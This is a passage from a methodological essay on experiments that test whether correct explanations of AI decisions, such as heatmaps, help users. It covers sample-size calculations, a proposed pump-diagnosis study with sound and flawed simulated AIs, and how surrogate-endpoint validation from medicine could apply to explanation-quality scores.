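To find that out, experimenters have to set the property themselves and keep everything else the same, as Baer and colleagues did with four levels of correctness. The earlier estimate of about 125 people per group for settling their comparison of 85% with 100% comes from the standard deviations they observed, 0.237 and 0.179. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 6.6 percentage points in a one-tailed test, the number of people needed per group is

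n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.237² + 0.179²) / 0.066² ≈ 126

They had 51 per group, which gave them a chance of about 47%. The same formula gives the numbers for other aims:

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a loss of 6.6 points | 126 |
| Detect a loss of 5 points | 219 |
| Detect a loss of 3 points | 606 |
| Rule out a loss of 10 points, if there is no loss | 55 |
| Rule out a loss of 10 points, if the true loss is 6.6 | 472 |

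Longer tests would help only a little, because most of the variation is between people. Doubling the number of test lines from 20 to 40 would reduce the number of people needed from 126 to about 112. Showing each person heatmaps with several levels of correctness would keep differences between people from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't suit a learning task, because someone who discovers the AI's rule with good heatmaps will still know it when the bad ones appear.

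A graded experiment also needs a group without explanations, to show whether poor explanations are useless or harmful, and a group that gets a placebo in the same format. A functional score can show whether the placebo contains information. When Papenmeier and colleagues highlighted four random words per tweet, the classifiers could still reproduce most of their original answers from those words alone. With a single random word, they did so in only 58% to 64% of cases, closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

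Baer and colleagues suggest testing more levels of correctness between 70% and 100% to locate a threshold. The task should also be easy enough for people to do better than chance even with the worst explanations, so that a floor effect isn't mistaken for a threshold. An experiment with four levels of correctness, a placebo group and a group without explanations would have 756 participants at 126 per group. Paying each of them £3.00, as Baer and colleagues did, would cost £2,268 before the recruitment platform's fees.

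### Varying the explanation and the AI separately

In that experiment the AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Real models can rely on the wrong evidence, so Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct.

The clinical study *Fool Me Once?* comes closest to this. Its 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Everyone worked in four conditions, in random order: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was.

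Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. But when only one of the AI's diagnosis and its explanation was correct, for example when a wrong diagnosis came with a highly rated explanation, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When both were correct or both were wrong, heatmaps and text together raised it by 4.3 points. Researchers would have missed both effects if they had ignored whether the AI was right.

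However, the radiologists rated whether explanations were medically correct, not whether they showed what the model used. If a model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a heatmap highlighting that label would be accurate, but the radiologists would presumably rate it poorly. An inaccurate heatmap for a sound model could highlight the same label. Experimenters have to know what the model uses to tell the two cases apart.

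### A full example

Suppose participants diagnose faulty pumps from a jagged line of pressure readings. They learn beforehand that a wide bump means a blockage and a wide dip means a leak. Two simulated AIs each diagnose 24 of 32 pumps correctly:

- The sound AI uses the bump or dip but misreads shallow ones.
- The flawed AI uses only whether the line rises or falls at the very end, which happens to match the fault in 24 cases.

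Each participant works with one AI and gets either no explanation or one kind of heatmap. This makes eight groups:

| | No heatmap | Placebo on another stretch | Heatmap on the bump or dip | Heatmap on the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound AI | Control | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| Flawed AI | Control | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

The experiment has three parts:

1. Participants diagnose the 32 pumps with the AI's answer and any heatmap in view. After each diagnosis, they learn what the fault was.
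2. They predict the AI's answers for 20 new pumps, without heatmaps. In every case, a clear bump or dip points to one fault and the end of the line to the other.
3. They say whether the AI should be used in a second factory with different pumps.

The two AIs have to make different mistakes in the first part. If they gave the same answers for every pump, people with the same heatmaps would see identical material, so the choice of AI couldn't affect their diagnoses.

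The main outcome is prediction accuracy in the second part, averaged across the two AIs so that simply assuming the AI looks at bumps and dips isn't mistaken for understanding it. Someone who makes that assumption will predict the sound AI correctly almost every time and the flawed one almost never, for an average of about 50%.

The main comparison is between the two groups with correct heatmaps and the two groups whose incorrect heatmaps highlight the bump, dip or end. Each pair includes one group that sees the bump or dip highlighted and one that sees the end highlighted, so neither the look nor the plausibility of the heatmaps can explain a difference between the pairs. If people do better whenever the bump or dip is highlighted, whichever AI they have, they benefit from seeing relevant evidence and not from the heatmap being correct. This seems quite likely for the diagnoses, because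 anyone who can find the bump hardly needs the AI.

People who settle on the wrong feature will get nearly all the predictions wrong, so accuracy will probably vary more than in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. With a standard deviation of 40 points, detecting a difference of 10 points in a two-sided test takes 252 people on each side of the comparison, or 126 per group. All eight groups would need 1,008 people. If a session takes 40 minutes, paying participants at the rate Baer and colleagues used would cost about £6,000. A pilot should first check the assumed standard deviation. Simulated users could also screen the materials, for instance to confirm that the placebo doesn't reveal the rule.

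The analysis can adapt the model from *Fool Me Once?*:

log-odds of a correct prediction = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × heatmap + b₃ × (AI × heatmap) + person + pump

The last two terms account for differences in people's skill at the task and in how hard each pump is to predict. The interaction b₃ measures the effect of correctness, which is whether the best place for the heatmap depends on which AI people have.

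For the diagnoses, the model also needs a term for whether the AI was right, along with its interactions. Analysing right and wrong advice separately isn't enough, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrates. Explanations significantly raised the share of correct advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overruled hardly changed (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). People therefore followed both kinds of advice slightly more often with explanations, and the two increases did not differ significantly. So the results don't show that explanations helped people to recognise good advice, although the separate comparisons seem to suggest it.

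Detecting such interactions takes many participants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported an odds ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.86) for the interaction between explanations and AI correctness, where 1 would mean no interaction. This result is compatible with explanations helping considerably more when the AI is wrong or when it is right.

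### Adding compactness

Researchers can also test compactness in the pump experiment without recruiting more people. A random half of each heatmap group would also see a list of ten stretches of the line, with the importance the heatmap gives each. Nine of the ten would have an importance of zero. The list would make the explanation longer without changing its content, so correctness and completeness would stay the same.

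With 378 people in each half, the experiment could detect an effect of about 8 points from the extra length. It could also detect whether length changes the benefit of correctness, but only if the change is very large, about 20 points. Comparing two differences takes four times as many people as comparing two halves to detect an effect of the same size.

Shortening an explanation by leaving out features that the AI does use is a different manipulation, because it also reduces completeness. Testing it would require a simulated AI that uses several stretches with different weights, and a short explanation that shows only the most important one. An experiment with both manipulations could show whether having less to read helps users and whether missing information harms them.

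### Outcomes, participants and realism

The choice of outcome can decide whether an experiment finds anything. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, had 69 people predict the moves of an AI that played a version of noughts and crosses, with one of two sets of explanations. Counting predictions as right or wrong showed a visible difference between the groups on only one of 17 moves. The researchers then measured how wrong each prediction was:

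error = |AI's value for its own move − AI's value for the predicted move|

A wrong prediction can be scored by how much lower the AI rates the predicted move than its own. If it rates its own move at 0.80 and the predicted move at 0.78, the error is only 0.02. By this measure, the groups visibly differed on six moves. Some of those differences may be noise, but wherever the AI rates several options, scoring errors this way gets more information from each answer than marking it right or wrong.

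Studies should also vary the difficulty of the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found in an experiment with mazes that explanations reduced over-reliance only when the mazes were hard. A study with one easy task could wrongly suggest that explanations never help. If people are supposed to learn from the AI, the study also needs a final test without it. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) included such a test. People did better while they had the AI's help, but no better afterwards than at the start, whether or not they had seen explanations.

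Invented tasks like the pumps give all participants the same knowledge, which makes the effect of correctness easier to isolate. They can't show what happens when experts bring their own knowledge, so at least one experiment should recruit people who do the real job. Experts are scarce, but each can judge many cases under several conditions. *Fool Me Once?* obtained about 6,800 judgements from its 85 participants this way. To limit carry-over between conditions, the researchers told participants that each one used a different AI. They recruited people who could read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, since this group knows enough to question the AI and is still likely to use its help.

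Researchers should also fix their main outcome, sample size and analysis in a public plan before collecting data, as Baer and colleagues did. The plan should state how the researchers will calculate each score, including the value that replaces deleted pixels. Otherwise, they can keep changing the settings until a score happens to match the human results.

Even a perfect experiment with simulated AIs can't show whether a functional score measures correctness, because the experimenters set correctness directly. To find out whether a score can replace user studies, researchers have to test it with real explanation methods.

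### Validating a score as a surrogate

Medical researchers have the same problem with the surrogates described earlier. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, states them as four conditions. Applied to an experiment that compares a new explanation method with an old one, they are:

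1. The new method improves user benefit.
2. The new method improves the score.
3. The score and user benefit are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the score, the method no longer affects user benefit.

Suppose a new method raises the average score from 0.6 to 0.8 and people's accuracy from 70% to 76%. Among explanations from the same method, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the score. The 0.2 increase in the average score then accounts for 4 of the 6 points. The other 2 points must come from something else about the method, so the score fails the fourth condition.

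A small experiment would probably miss those 2 points, and the score would wrongly pass. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as one reason researchers moved beyond single trials. Another problem is that the score and the outcome may share a cause, such as a clear photograph. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* distinguishes adjusting for a surrogate from controlling it experimentally. A graded experiment controls correctness, so it complements this kind of analysis.

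The usual approach now is to combine many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe how it works at two levels. The individual level is the correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, which for explanations would be the correlation across single explanations. At the trial level, researchers check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. With explanations, each trial i would randomly assign people to one of two methods and record the difference in average score (α_i) and in user benefit (β_i). Researchers would then fit a line across trials:

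β_i = a + b × α_i + error_i

For a good surrogate, b is positive, the errors are small, and a is zero, which means that methods with equal scores help users equally. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in user benefit that the line explains.

Developers could use the line to calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in score that reliably predicts some benefit. Suppose people gain 2 points of accuracy for every 0.1 increase in score, and predictions for new trials can be off by up to 3 points. The score would then have to rise by more than 0.15 to reliably predict a benefit. With a smaller gain, developers would still need to run a user study.

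There is no agreed minimum for the correlation. The German agency IQWiG, which assesses medical treatments, considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85. By the usual formula for that interval, an observed correlation of 0.95 would meet this standard with about 15 trials, but a correlation of 0.90 would need about 86.

Noise in the human results makes this harder. With 126 people per group, a standard deviation of 20 points in accuracy, and true differences between methods that typically vary by 3 points, each measured difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. Even a perfect score would then have a correlation of only about 0.77 with the measured benefits. Technology companies face the same problem when they look for quick substitutes for long-term outcomes. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) compares 69 candidate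 measures across 262 online experiments and finds that only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit was real. An analysis of explanation scores therefore has to model the noise, and a few large trials may be more useful than many small ones.

Trial-level evidence is worth the effort because correlations across individuals can mislead. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack signal higher risk, so doctors expected suppressing them to save lives. The CAST trial randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to drugs that suppress the extra beats, and *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* reports that suppression was associated with higher mortality. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually perform acceptably across patients but less often across treatments.

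Weir and Taylor describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is a plausible mechanism, the second is a correlation with the outcome, and the highest is evidence from many randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Arguments that correct explanations must help people belong to the lowest level, and the correlations in the image studies belong to the second. No functional score for explanations appears to have reached the highest level.

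Validating one measure as a substitute for another can take a lot of evidence. For blood pressure, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 people, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Even so, the benefits differed between classes of drugs, and the result doesn't automatically apply to non-drug treatments. Similarly, an explanation-quality score validated for finding faults in image classifiers might not work for fraud decisions or text explanations.

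Researchers can calculate a new score for explanations that people saw years ago, whereas doctors usually can't take a new measurement from patients in an old trial. To do this, researchers need the model, the inputs, the exact explanations, each participant's answers, and a record of the task and who took part. If researchers published all of this with their user studies, every new comparison of methods would add a data point for every score. They could then leave out one trial at a time, predict its result from the others, and check how often the method with the better score was the one that helped people more.
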